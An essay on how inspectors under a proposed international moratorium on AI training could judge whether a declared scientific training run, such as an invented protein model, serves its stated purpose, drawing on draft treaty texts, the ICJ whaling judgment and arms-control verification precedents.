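# Documentary and personnel evidence that an AI training run serves its declared scientific purpose

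## The exemption and the question an inspector must answer

A moratorium on AI training is an agreed halt on the training of AI models above a stated size or capability. During training, computers adjust a model's internal numbers, often billions of them, until the model performs well on a large body of examples. Using the finished model is called inference, and the proposals described below would let it continue. Drafters measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that the chips carry out.

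A moratorium targets general-purpose models, which can write, program and plan. But developers also use the same chips and much the same mathematics to train models that predict the shapes of proteins, the weather or the properties of new alloys. Halting this work would considerably harm medicine and science and, if the models are truly narrow, add little safety. Drafters therefore have reason to exempt narrow scientific training from the moratorium, but the exemption gives anyone who wants to train something else a reason to call it science. A state, laboratory or company (the declarant) reports a training run and states its scientific purpose, which makes it a declared run. The treaty's verification body then sends an inspector to judge whether the stated purpose is the true one.

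No such treaty is in force. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reported that the governments of the United States and China have so far refused to slow AI through regulation. Donald Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit on 19 November 2026 that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He and Xi Jinping agreed during that trip that humans should be involved in military decisions, according to the US Treasury Secretary's account in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, but that agreement does not concern training. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reported on 3 December that the developer Anthropic has postponed the main training stage of its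 next flagship model by at least six weeks, but that voluntary decision binds no one else.

New proposals to pause AI development keep leaving room for science. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a ten-year pause that would work by ending production of chips capable of training. In *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, published in Mint, three of them allow for internationally governed "scientific preserves" where such chips would still serve declared research. They give the idea one sentence and do not explain how anyone would check that the research is what its owners declare.

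### A draft agreement

The most complete text to work from, a year older, is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which has fifteen articles with commentary and was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The agreement is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues present the draft as an illustration, treat its numbers as guesses, and concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

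Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need a report beforehand, approval and monitoring, and runs below 10²² would need none of these. A lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of models that already existed when the agreement took effect. These limits are strict by current standards, since DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues set them low on purpose because better algorithms have historically cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year, so a run of fixed size produces a more capable model as time passes.

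For a run in the middle band, the declarant would hand over all training code, all training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The treaty's technical agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would have supervised access to the data and could request any further documents. Before the run starts, on-site inspectors from the United States and China would each have to check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, then approve the run in writing. During training, the agency could ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model, and could order a pause. *Article IV*, a variant on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is looser. It has no approved list and requires no signatures from inspectors, and a run counts as approved if the agency does not respond or ask for more time within thirty days.

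The exemption appears in two articles of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Article IV lets the agency grant carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General deems safe, but the United States or China may veto them. (In the website variant, a carve-out needs a two-thirds vote of the treaty's executive council.) A carve-out can permit a run above 10²⁴ FLOP under oversight or give a smaller run a presumption of approval. Article VIII, on research, permits and encourages work on specific applications, including drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling, provided that it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". Permitted uses are part of what a state gets for joining. Scher and colleagues model their preamble on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, which restrains nuclear weapons while promising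 its members the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology.

A report does not have to state the run's purpose, however. In a preparatory stage that Scher and colleagues sketch, the United States and China would tell each other once a year what their high-consequence systems are for, but Article IV requires only code, data and size. If a run breaks the limits without authorisation, the parties would assume that it aims at superintelligence, whatever its actual motive. That presumption does not help inspectors assess a declared run that stays within the limits. An exemption for science needs a further document stating the question the model will help to answer, who wants the answer, who is paying and what will happen to the model afterwards. The natural way to obtain this document is through the power to request further documents. What counts as a scientific purpose in law is a separate question.

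### A protein model as an example

Suppose that a national research institute declares a protein model. The institute and the model are invented. The declaration gives a total of 5 × 10²³ FLOP and a cluster of 512 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, which is about 40 per cent of the peak speed of an H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia. The duration follows by division:

512 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.05 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second

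5 × 10²³ ÷ 2.05 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 2.44 million seconds, or about 28 days

The run is half the size of the smallest prohibited run and fifty times the reporting threshold. If the chips are H100s, the cluster is 32 times the size of the largest that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities. So the institute must report the run, and if there were a carve-out for medical or biological models, the run would have a presumption of approval.

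How soon the cluster would reach a ceiling depends on what its chips are used for. It would reach the 10²⁴ ceiling after another 28 days of training the same model, but would pass the lower ceiling of 10²³ in less than six days if it were used to further train an existing general-purpose model.

### What code, data and chips can show

Inspectors can check much of the institute's declaration by technical means. They can read the code to see whether it builds a protein model, and sample the data to see whether it contains protein sequences or text from the web. They can count the chips and compare power draw and network traffic with what a 28-day run of this size should produce. Under Article VII of *If Anyone Builds It*, the agency could also rerun a declared workload in its own facility. At best, these checks establish what the chips computed, from what data and at what scale. Scher and colleagues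 designed chip monitoring to establish this much, in order to rule out prohibited activities such as an oversized run, but they describe research on the methods as nascent, so even this is uncertain. Purpose, however, is not a property of the computation, and the same run can serve the stated science, another aim, or both. Two institutes could run identical code on identical data and produce identical models, one to study enzymes and the other to rehearse for a forbidden project. The approved list of techniques helps somewhat, because an unfamiliar training method in the code would suggest forbidden research. But a run that keeps to approved methods still teaches its engineers how to keep 512 chips working together for a month, and inspectors cannot tell from the code who intends to use that knowledge.

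### Three hypotheses

An inspector therefore has three accounts of the protein model to compare. In the first, *science only*, biologists want the model for the reason they gave and nobody has other plans for it. A project can fit this account even if it is late, badly managed and scientifically dull.

In the second account, *a staged purpose*, nobody at the institute needs a protein model. The chips may really be processing protein data, but the declarant wants something else, such as a trial of software for a later prohibited run or a lawful reason to keep a large cluster and a practised team together. The research plan, the notebooks and the staff's rehearsed answers are then staged evidence, meaning records, publications or testimony produced or arranged to make a false purpose look true.

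The third account is *real science with an undeclared second use*. The biologists are sincere and will use the model, but engineers are using the same run to work out how to train general-purpose systems far more cheaply. Scher and colleagues class that work as restricted research. Nobody has forged anything, and most of the biologists may not know about the second use.

An inspector should remember, before suspecting every laboratory, that a declarant with a forbidden aim could instead hide the cluster or quietly run a smaller one. Scher and colleagues think that the authorities could find sites with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100, so 512 chips fall in the doubtful range. A hidden run of this size on 16 chips would take about a year, by their assumptions about speed. But a hidden run, if discovered, would be presumed to have the worst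 motive, whereas a declared run comes with written approval from two governments. A false declaration may well be safer for a patient cheat, if the science is convincing.

The three accounts matter because one piece of evidence can separate two of them and be useless for the third. The measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false:

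likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if the claim is false)

The same division can compare any two accounts. Suppose, with invented figures, that an inspector would find a laboratory notebook recording months of failed protein experiments in 80 per cent of honest projects and 20 per cent of staged ones. The ratio is 4, so the notebook is useful evidence for honest science over staging. If real biologists are working on a project that also has a second use, however, they keep the same notebook, so the figure is again 80 per cent and the ratio is 1. No number of such notebooks would help the inspector decide whether there is a second use. Evidence of that has to come from something the biology does not explain, such as an engineer whose skills the project does not need or measurements that no biologist asked for.

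### Five kinds of evidence and who holds them

Five kinds of evidence that a project leaves among people and institutions can bear on its purpose. The right-hand column matters most for corroboration, which is support for a claim from a source the declarant does not control.

| Kind | In the case of the protein model | Held by the declarant | Possible outside holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | Research proposal, approvals, request for computing time | Institute and its committees | Foreign partners, outside reviewers |
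| Funding | Grant award, budget, invoices | Finance office | Independent funders, banks, suppliers |
| Records | Notebooks, instrument files, logs of computing jobs | Laboratory, its own data centre | Commercial data centre, contract laboratories |
| Publications | Papers, released model, deposited data | Drafts and unpublished results | Journals, public databases, users elsewhere |
| Interviews | Accounts of who did what, and why | Current staff | Former staff, collaborators abroad |

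Whose records count as independent evidence depends on who makes the declaration. If a private company declares the protein model, a public grant agency's records can corroborate its claim. If the state is the declarant, the grant agency, the university and quite possibly the data centre all answer to the party under inspection, so the only independent sources are foreign partners, foreign suppliers and the public record.

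Inspectors would also have uneven access to the five kinds of evidence under the draft agreement. Logs of computing jobs fall within chip monitoring, and anyone can read a publication. No provision specifically covers plans and accounts, so an inspector would depend on the agency's power to request further documents about a run. Article IX would let the United States and China interview researchers who once worked on restricted topics or now work in adjacent areas, monitor their employment, and place auditors inside "projects difficult to distinguish from restricted research". It would cover a protein modeller who had never worked on restricted topics only if the agency treated protein modelling as an adjacent area.

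The researcher's home state may oversee these interviews, which in practice means that one of its officials, a minder, sits in the room. Article IX in *If Anyone Builds It* has the treaty's own agency conduct the interviews and does not mention oversight by the home state. Staff could also come forward without an interview. Scher and colleagues extend whistleblower protection, including asylum for the person and their family, to anyone who reports in good faith that a declaration is false.

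## What counts as a scientific purpose

An inspector needs a standard for judging the files before reading them. Drafters of an AI exemption could draw on several treaties that ban an activity but make an exception for research. The International Court of Justice tested one such exception against a large state programme in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), with documents and expert witnesses from both sides. Australia brought the case, claiming that Japan was hunting whales commercially in the Southern Ocean and calling it science.

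### The exception for research whaling

The members of the 1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling act through the International Whaling Commission, which decided in 1982 to set all catch limits for commercial whaling at zero. But Article VIII of the convention lets a government permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", in whatever numbers and on whatever conditions it thinks fit, and exempts this whaling from the rest of the treaty. The government must report each permit. The Commission's Scientific Committee reviews the proposal beforehand but cannot block it. Article VIII also requires the whalers to process the carcasses as far as practicable, and the government may let them sell the meat.

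Japan objected to the ban on commercial whaling, withdrew its objection in 1986, and started a research programme called JARPA in the first season after the ban took effect for it. Over 18 years, JARPA crews killed more than 6,700 Antarctic minke whales. JARPA II followed without a break in November 2005, and the case concerned only that programme. Australia quoted a Japanese official who had said in 1983 that the government wanted whaling to continue "in some form or another". Japan replied that the argument for the ban had been a lack of data about whale stocks, so it made sense to begin collecting data at once. Either account explains why JARPA started so promptly, so the timing is weak evidence for both.

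### The two-step test

Japan first argued that judges could ask only whether its decision to grant whaling permits was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or in bad faith. Near the end of the hearings, it accepted the stricter standard that the decision had to be objectively reasonable. The Court held that a government may refuse a permit or attach conditions to it, but whether the whaling is for science "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". The Court expected Japan to explain the objective basis for its view.

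Under the test in paragraph 67 of the judgment, the judges first ask whether the programme involves scientific research at all. If it does, they decide whether the killing is "for purposes of" that research by examining whether the programme's design and implementation are reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. A programme has to pass both steps, so one that contains real science can still fail.

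At the first step the Court declined to define science. Australia had proposed four criteria, based largely on the evidence of its expert witness Marc Mangel: defined and achievable objectives, appropriate methods (with killing only as a last resort), peer review, and no harm to whale stocks. The judges thought these criteria described well-conceived research rather than the meaning of the treaty's words. Peer review, for instance, is common practice, but work can be scientific without it.

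The judges also limited the second step. They would not assess the merit or importance of the objectives, or ask whether the programme was the best possible way to achieve them. They would look at the decision to use lethal methods, the scale of the killing, how Japan chose its sample sizes, how the planned catch compared with the actual catch, the time frame, the scientific output and the coordination with related research.

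The Court observed in paragraph 97 that states often pursue several goals with one policy, and that an objective test does not depend on the intentions of individual officials. A research programme can still be scientific if an official hopes it will keep whaling crews employed, but that hope cannot justify killing more whales than the research needs. The Court said that the research objectives alone "must be sufficient to justify the programme as designed and implemented".

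This test suits an inspector, who can compare a plan with its aim but cannot observe motives. Its weakness is that a project with a hidden second motive passes if the declared science fully accounts for its size and design.

### JARPA II under the test

Japan gave JARPA II four objectives: to monitor the Antarctic ecosystem, to model competition among whale species, to track changes in the structure of whale stocks, and to improve the rules for managing minke catches. The Court accepted without much discussion that systematically collecting data for these objectives was, broadly, scientific research. It decided the case at the second step, mostly on the basis of numbers.

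| Species | Planned catch per season | Period for detecting a change | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minke | 850, plus or minus 10 per cent | 6 years | 853 in the first season, about 450 a year on average, 103 in 2012–13 |
| Fin | 50 after a two-year trial | 12 years | 18 in seven seasons, ten of them in the first |
| Humpback | 50 after a two-year trial | 12 years | None |

Both sides agreed that data on internal organs and stomach contents could come only from dead whales, so the Court did not find lethal methods unreasonable in themselves. It asked whether Japan had considered killing fewer whales and relying more on biopsies, satellite tags and sightings. The Commission's guidelines called for such an assessment, and Japan itself claimed to kill no more than it considered necessary. When a judge asked to see the analysis, Japan pointed to two documents. One was a single page from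 1997 summarising a disagreement within the Scientific Committee. The other dated from 2007, after JARPA II had begun, and discussed the earlier programme. The judges found no evidence of a feasibility study, and they did not hear from the scientists who had designed JARPA II.

Japan had raised the minke catch from about 400 a season to 850 and added two species. It attributed the increase to the new programme's more ambitious objectives, above all the model of competition among species. The judges found that the two research plans overlapped considerably in their subjects, aims and methods. Japan had launched JARPA II before the Scientific Committee had finished reviewing JARPA, saying that it wanted to avoid a gap in the data. But it could have avoided a gap by continuing at the old level of at most 440 minke whales a season, and it could not explain why it had not done so during the trial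 years.

The choice of sample size deserves the closest attention, because an AI developer could do the same thing with computing. Japan used a standard statistical formula that Australia did not dispute. One part of the research plan concerned the share of mature female minke whales that are pregnant. If that share starts at 90 per cent, the number of whales needed each year to detect a decline is as follows:

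| Annual decline to be detected | Whales a year, over 6 years | Whales a year, over 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1,617 | 213 |
| 1.5 per cent | 663 | 87 |
| 2 per cent | 348 | 45 |

The same question can thus justify catching 45 whales a year or 1,617. A planner who wants a large catch needs only to choose a short period and a small change, and each choice looks like a technical detail. Japan chose six years and a decline of between 1 and 1.5 per cent. It gave little or no reason for such choices for most of the quantities it proposed to measure, and the results were repeatedly close to 850. Australia argued that Japan had started from 850 and worked backwards. The Court did not find this proven, but held that the missing explanations lent it support. Japan also changed its reasons for the six-year period, and its own expert, the Norwegian scientist Lars Walløe, called the period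 arbitrary.

The samples of the two larger species, fin and humpback whales, were too small. Japan itself calculated that detecting the chosen change in their age at maturity would take at least 131 animals of each species a year, but it planned to take only 50 of each. A random sample of fin whales was also impossible, because Japan's ships could not haul the larger ones on board and most of the population lived north of the research area. These defects also weakened the case for the minke catch. Japan had said it needed 850 minke whales largely to model competition among the three species, and the programme could not produce usable data on the other two.

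The actual catches weakened Japan's case further. Japan had dropped humpbacks at the request of the Commission's chair, and it attributed the shortfall in minke whales to a fire aboard its main ship and sabotage by anti-whaling activists. The Court thought it plausible that sabotage had played some part, but noted that the catch had already fallen to 505 and 551 in the two seasons before the incidents Japan cited. Japan never revised its objectives or targets to fit the smaller catch. It argued that fewer whales could still yield useful results over a longer period or at lower accuracy, but this cast doubt on whether it had needed a target of 850.

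The judges gave less space to the remaining factors. JARPA II had no end date, and they thought a time frame with intermediate targets would have been more appropriate. It had killed about 3,600 minke whales, but Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers from it. One used data from seven whales and the other from two, and neither concerned the programme's objectives. Japan's evidence of cooperation with other institutes related to the earlier programme. These findings would be weak evidence on their own, because the main results were not due for six or twelve years, and Walløe suggested that foreign scientists would have had personal and political reasons to stay away from a programme that killed whales.

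The Court accepted that Japan could sell the meat to pay for the research, but not that it could kill extra whales to raise funds. The 2007 paper called lethal methods "more desirable" because they could recover the cost of research, and Walløe had the impression that funding had influenced the sample sizes, but did not object to this. In 2012 the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency had told a parliamentary committee that the programme was necessary for a stable supply of minke meat. Given paragraph 97, such a remark could not decide the case, but the Court used it to answer Japan's argument that commercial whalers take only valuable species whereas scientists also take species of little value. The remark showed that minke, which made up nearly the whole catch, was prized as food.

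The Court held by twelve votes to four that the permits were not "for purposes of scientific research", and it ordered Japan to revoke them and grant no more under JARPA II. It did not find that the hunt was commercial. It read the bans as covering all whaling except research and traditional subsistence hunting by aboriginal peoples, so Australia did not have to prove the programme's real purpose. An AI treaty could be drafted the same way, so that an inspector would have to decide only whether the declared science accounts for the run.

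The majority also held, by thirteen votes to three, that Japan had met its procedural duties by submitting the plan on time with the required information. *Separate Opinion of Judge Bhandari* objected that formal compliance was not compliance in substance. On either view, complete paperwork was not enough to justify the programme.

### The dissents

The four dissenting judges were Hisashi Owada, Ronny Abraham, Mohamed Bennouna and Abdulqawi Yusuf. Their objections matter to anyone borrowing the test, because a state that fails an inspection will repeat them.

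Owada (2014), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Owada*, disagreed with the majority's understanding of the convention's basic character and with how they interpreted and applied it. Bennouna (2014), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Bennouna*, did not think that JARPA II was commercial, and he similarly complained that the Court had put itself in the place of the convention's own bodies. This objection has some force for whaling, because Article VIII lets the government concerned grant permits. It would have much less force under the draft AI agreement, which gives inspectors and an international agency the power to approve runs.

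*Dissenting opinion of Judge Abraham* (Abraham, 2014) disputes the majority's reading of "for purposes of". Abraham argued that the phrase refers to the aims a state really pursues, and that the majority had instead reviewed how well Japan designed its research, though badly designed research is still research. Because Australia was in effect accusing Japan of bad faith, and the law presumes good faith, he would have required very strong evidence. He would have ruled against a programme only if its means were manifestly unsuitable for its stated aims or its sample was manifestly excessive. He found neither, and thought the majority had relied on an accumulation of doubts, when "doubts are not proof". He conceded that Japan had explained its choices poorly, but Walløe had calculated that detecting changes over six years would take about 900 minke whales.

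But his two situations are close to the majority's own test. Abraham would infer a state's real aims from a mismatch between means and ends, and the majority examined the same evidence. They differ over how large the mismatch must be and which side an unclear record should count against. The fin whale plan comes close to showing a large enough mismatch even for Abraham, because Japan calculated that it needed 131 whales but planned to take 50, and its ships could not handle the larger ones. Abraham is more persuasive when he objects to adding the doubts together. Several of the majority's criticisms of the minke figure stem from one failing, that Japan did not explain its choices, so together they are no stronger than that one failing.

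Yusuf (2014) argued in *Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf* that the test of reasonable design had no basis in the treaty. He thought the Court should have applied Article VIII, the procedural rules and the Commission's guidelines, and left the assessment of research design to the Scientific Committee. That committee had recommended using JARPA II data in its own work. In earlier years it had advised against a Korean proposal and criticised a Soviet one, which suggested to him that it could recognise poor proposals. He found it paradoxical that the programme could be scientific research but not be for purposes of scientific research. He also noted that the majority called the samples unreasonably large without saying what a reasonable sample would be.

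The paradox is easier to resolve than Yusuf allows. If a laboratory needs 100 chips for an experiment and runs it on 1,000, every chip does scientific work, but the experiment did not need the other 900. His appeal to the Scientific Committee is also weaker than it seems. The committee could not stop a permit and generally adopted no view when its members disagreed, and 63 participants did not take part in its review of the JARPA II plan because they thought it should finish assessing JARPA first. The committee's use of the data shows that the data were real, which the majority had accepted, but not that Japan needed 850 whales to obtain them.

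His complaint about the missing number is the most serious objection to the judgment, because a state that wants to comply cannot tell from the ruling how large a catch would have been lawful. The judges could leave the number out because they were ruling on a programme that had run for years and that Japan had failed to explain. Inspectors who must approve a training run in advance will eventually need a number, because the institute will ask how many FLOP they would accept.

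### What Japan did next

Japan cancelled its Antarctic catch for the following season and sent ships only for non-lethal surveys. It then drew up a new twelve-year programme, NEWREP-A, under which it planned to catch 333 minke whales a season (39 per cent of the old target) and no other species. In May 2015, while Japan was pressing to resume the catch, Nelson Coelho wrote on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog that Owada's dissent helps to explain why the judgment might not have convinced the Japanese authorities. Expert reviewers for the Commission's Scientific Committee concluded that year that the new proposal did not demonstrate the need to kill whales, but Japan went ahead in December and took all 333.

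Two months earlier, Japan had told the United Nations that it no longer accepted the Court's jurisdiction over disputes about research on the living resources of the sea. At the end of 2018 it announced it was leaving the whaling convention. It stopped hunting in the Antarctic the next year and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters in July 2019.

Japan may have corrected a badly designed programme after a court identified its faults, or it may have learned to describe the hunt so that it would pass the court's test. NEWREP-A's end date and smaller sample are consistent with both explanations. Once a test is public, declarants write their plans to meet it, so a good fit between plan and purpose becomes weaker evidence than it was before. Japan's later return to commercial whaling does not settle the matter, because Japan had always said it wanted the research to help bring commercial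 whaling back.

### Three other rules on purpose

Under Article II of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, a toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, agriculture, research, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and the "types and quantities" are consistent with that purpose. A laboratory that studies antidotes can justify a few grams of nerve agent but hardly a tank of it, whatever its staff intend. This is close to the whaling test, except that the drafters wrote it into the treaty, so judges did not have to derive it. For the most dangerous chemicals, they also set a fixed limit of one tonne per state for all permitted purposes combined. The draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues has no equivalent fixed limit, because a carve-out can lift its ceiling.

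In 2013 the parties to the London Protocol, which controls dumping at sea, went further in defining research. They adopted an amendment on marine geoengineering, which includes fertilising the ocean with iron so that plankton grow and absorb carbon dioxide. The amendment binds nobody until two thirds of the parties have accepted it. It allows a government to permit ocean fertilisation only if the government judges the project to be legitimate scientific research. The proposal must address a question that will add to scientific knowledge, justify its scale, methods and location, and explain why other methods could not reasonably achieve the result. It must also go through peer review. Nobody may profit directly from the experiment, economic interests must not influence its design, and the scientists must commit to publishing the results.

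Much of this resembles what Australia asked for in the whaling case. The judges refused to read such criteria into a treaty that did not contain them, but drafters could write them into a new one. The rule against profit would be hard to apply to AI, since an exemption is meant to protect uses such as drug discovery, and most drug developers are companies.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the strictest wording and the lightest procedure. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models specifically developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. A second purpose defeats the exclusion, whereas under paragraph 97 of the whaling judgment it would not. But developers do not have to declare anything to rely on the exclusion, and the article contains no test of quantity or design. This is workable because the Act mainly regulates products, and a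 company that sells its research model for other uses loses the exclusion and becomes subject to the ordinary rules. Under a moratorium, the training itself is the danger, so a regulator who waited for a product would act too late.

Whether a sincere protein project with an undeclared second use breaks the rule depends on the rule's wording. If the exemption covers runs "for purposes of" science, the run is lawful as long as biology alone justifies it. A "sole purpose" requirement would make it unlawful, but read literally, it would also rule out nearly every large run, because engineers always learn something they could use elsewhere. An exemption would work better if it applied the whaling test to size and design and separately banned using an exempt run for restricted research. Inspectors could check size and design largely by arithmetic, but they would need evidence about people to enforce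 the ban.

### Questions for the protein model

An inspector who follows the Court would ask first why the institute's run is 5 × 10²³ FLOP and not smaller. A good answer resembles the whale table. The institute would train several small models, measure how the error in predicted protein shapes falls as computation increases, and extend the curve. Suppose, with invented figures, that the error is proportional to C⁻⁰·¹, where C is the total FLOP, and take a run of 10²³ FLOP as the baseline:

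| Reduction in error sought | Computation needed | Time on the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 16 days |
| 15 per cent | 5.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 29 days |
| 20 per cent | 9.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 53 days |

The declared run corresponds to an improvement of about 15 per cent. The formula cannot show why the institute needs 15 per cent rather than 10, just as the whaling formula could not show why Japan needed to detect a decline of 1.5 per cent rather than 2. The reason has to come from biology. For example, chemists might be unable to use a predicted binding site until the error is below a certain value. If the institute cannot name such a value, or if each of its technical choices happens to lead to 28 days on 512 chips, it may have chosen its target and methods to fit the cluster.

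The remaining factors translate as follows.

| Factor in the whaling case | Question for the institute | Answer that should prompt more questions |
|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal methods | Could an existing protein model, or a smaller one, answer the question, and who checked before the declaration? | A study written after the inspector asked for it |
| Overlap with JARPA | What can this run do that the institute's last one could not? | New objectives, but the same data and methods at several times the scale |
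| Planned and actual catch | If training stopped early or changed course, how did the scientific plan change? | A much smaller run that is said to serve every original aim |
| Time frame | When does the project end, and what happens to the cluster then? | No end date, or a series of runs without intermediate targets |
| Scientific output | Which results are due, and when? | Results that do not concern the stated question |
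| Cooperation | Which other protein laboratories contribute to the work or are waiting for the model? | None, in a field where laboratories usually share models |
| Sale of meat | What of value would the run produce if the science failed? | A by-product that explains the size of the run better than the science does |

In the last row, the tested software and experienced team that a run leaves behind correspond to the meat. Under the Court's reasoning, the institute may welcome these benefits and even use them to win funding, as long as it does not make the run larger to obtain them.

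Some of these questions cannot be answered before the run. The Court ruled almost four years after Australia filed its case and more than eight years after JARPA II began, so it could compare what Japan had promised with what it had caught and published. An inspector deciding whether to approve a run can assess only the design: the size, the alternatives, the end date and the partners. The burden of explanation can reasonably fall on the institute at that stage, because it is asking for permission and nobody has accused it of deception. Abraham's presumption of good faith applies more strongly later, when an inspector proposes to report that a project already under way is deceptive.

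The inspector can look for a second use by applying the principle of paragraph 97 to each part of the project as well as to the whole. The biologists list the staff, chips, software and measurements they need to answer their question, and the inspector compares the list with what the institute has assembled. If the project employs six people who specialize in training models across many chips, and the biologists can explain the need for only two, the inspector should ask what the other four are there to do.

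## Research plans, approvals and funding

The biologists' list of what they need is better evidence if they wrote it before any inspector asked for it. Most research projects produce such a list because scientists have to persuade a funder, a committee and the managers of a computer that the work deserves money and computing time. An inspector should ask for the documents the scientists submitted or presented for this purpose, with drafts and dates, rather than a summary that the institute writes for the inspection.

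### What to request before the run

The proposal should state a question narrow enough that the project could fail to answer it. A goal such as "advancing protein modelling" would cover almost any run. If the institute proposes to predict where drug molecules bind to forty families of bacterial enzymes, an inspector can work out which proteins belong in the training data, how accurate the model must be and which chemists would want it.

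The institute should explain the amount of data and the size of the model as well as the total FLOP, because the three are linked. For the transformer, the design behind most language models and many protein models, engineers estimate the computation as follows:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × items of data read

Suppose the institute's model has 20 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and its data contain 400 billion amino acids, the units that make up proteins. A run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP then processes about 4.2 trillion amino acids, so it goes through the data about ten times. The inspector should ask why the run needs ten passes. If smaller runs showed that the error stops falling after four, the declared scientific purpose accounts for only about two fifths of the run's computation.

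The inspector should request records of those smaller runs separately, because few teams commit a month of computing to a design they have never tried. Runs at a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of the full size would take the institute's cluster about 41 minutes, 7 hours and 3 days. The largest, at 5 × 10²² FLOP, is above the draft agreement's reporting threshold, so the treaty agency should already have a report of it, and the institute cannot easily invent it afterwards. If the institute has no small runs, it may have relied on another laboratory's published results, which the inspector can look up.

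The plan should also state in advance how the institute will judge the finished model, for example by its error on 200 protein structures that a partner laboratory has measured but not released. Without an agreed measure, the institute can call any result a success or use it to justify another run. An end date is more convincing if other commitments end with it, such as the chip rental or the engineers' contracts.

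Naming the users of a project's output helps to explain its scale. In November 2004 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2004), which checks that states keep nuclear material out of weapons, reported that Iran had raised the planned capacity of a fuel plant from 30 to 40 tonnes a year and had named two reactors that would use the fuel, one needing about 25 tonnes and the other about 10. Inspectors could add up these needs and see that about 5 tonnes were left over, a margin that any cautious engineer might want. The protein institute should identify its users just as specifically. A letter from a chemist who has set aside laboratory time to test the predictions is stronger evidence than ten letters calling the project exciting.

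Approval minutes show whether anyone examined the plan. The inspector should read the full minutes, including the discussion of other projects. If the committee cut two other proposals and asked why this one needed 512 chips, its approval is some evidence that the run serves its declared purpose. If the minutes record each approval in a single line, the committee may have been following instructions, or it may just have been lazy, as many honest committees are.

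Amendments can reveal more than the original plan. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004) describes a uranium plant whose design, as Iran submitted it in 2000, included a line for making metal from depleted uranium. Inspectors visiting in 2002 noticed that Iran had changed the line to natural uranium. Either metal can serve as radiation shielding, but natural uranium contains more of the isotope that enrichment concentrates. This small technical change gave the inspectors a reason to ask about the stated use, and Iran later acknowledged that it had wanted the metal for its laser enrichment programme as well as for shielding. In an AI project, a similar change might be a late switch to a more general model design or the addition of text to a set of protein data.

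### Who pays, and for what

A grant is useful evidence if the funder wanted the science and could have turned the project down. If a foundation awarded the money before anyone had proposed an exemption, nobody had a reason to make the project look more scientific to inspectors. An award made a month after the exemption took effect is much weaker evidence, particularly if the state is the declarant and also controls the funder.

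The inspector should then read the conditions of the funding. A funder of biology normally wants results, and may require the institute to publish them or deposit its data. A sponsor that asks for the training software and the cluster's performance records, but shows no interest in the protein model, is paying for something other than biology. That may be an ordinary commercial arrangement, such as a chip maker wanting to know how its product performs, but the declaration should mention it.

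The budget allows a closer check. Suppose, with invented prices, that the institute rents its chips for $2.50 an hour each and expects chemists to test 300 predictions at $2,000 apiece:

| Budget line | In the institute's budget | Needed for the declared aim |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for the main run | $860,000 | $860,000 |
| Chips for the smaller runs | $95,000 | $95,000 |
| Specialists in large-scale training, one year | $1.2 million for six | $400,000 for two |
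| Laboratory tests of predictions | $30,000 for 15 proteins | $600,000 for 300 proteins |
| Total | $2.19 million | $1.96 million |

The totals are close, so an inspector who compared only those would miss the large differences between individual lines. The lack of funding for laboratory work suggests that the declared purpose is staged, since perhaps nobody intends to use the model. It is weaker evidence of an undeclared second use alongside real biology, because sincere biologists would have fought for their laboratory money. The four extra engineers are better evidence of that. Both mismatches also have innocent explanations. The grant scheme may pay only for computing, with a partner university funding the tests, or the engineers may divide their time among several projects. The inspector can check these explanations by asking for the partner's budget or the engineers' other assignments.

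At an assumed $30,000 each, 512 chips cost about $15 million before buildings and networking. A 28-day run takes up about 1.5 per cent of a five-year working life, so a protein model alone cannot justify the purchase. The institute needs to show who will use the cluster for the rest of the time, and the inspector should treat that schedule as part of the plan.

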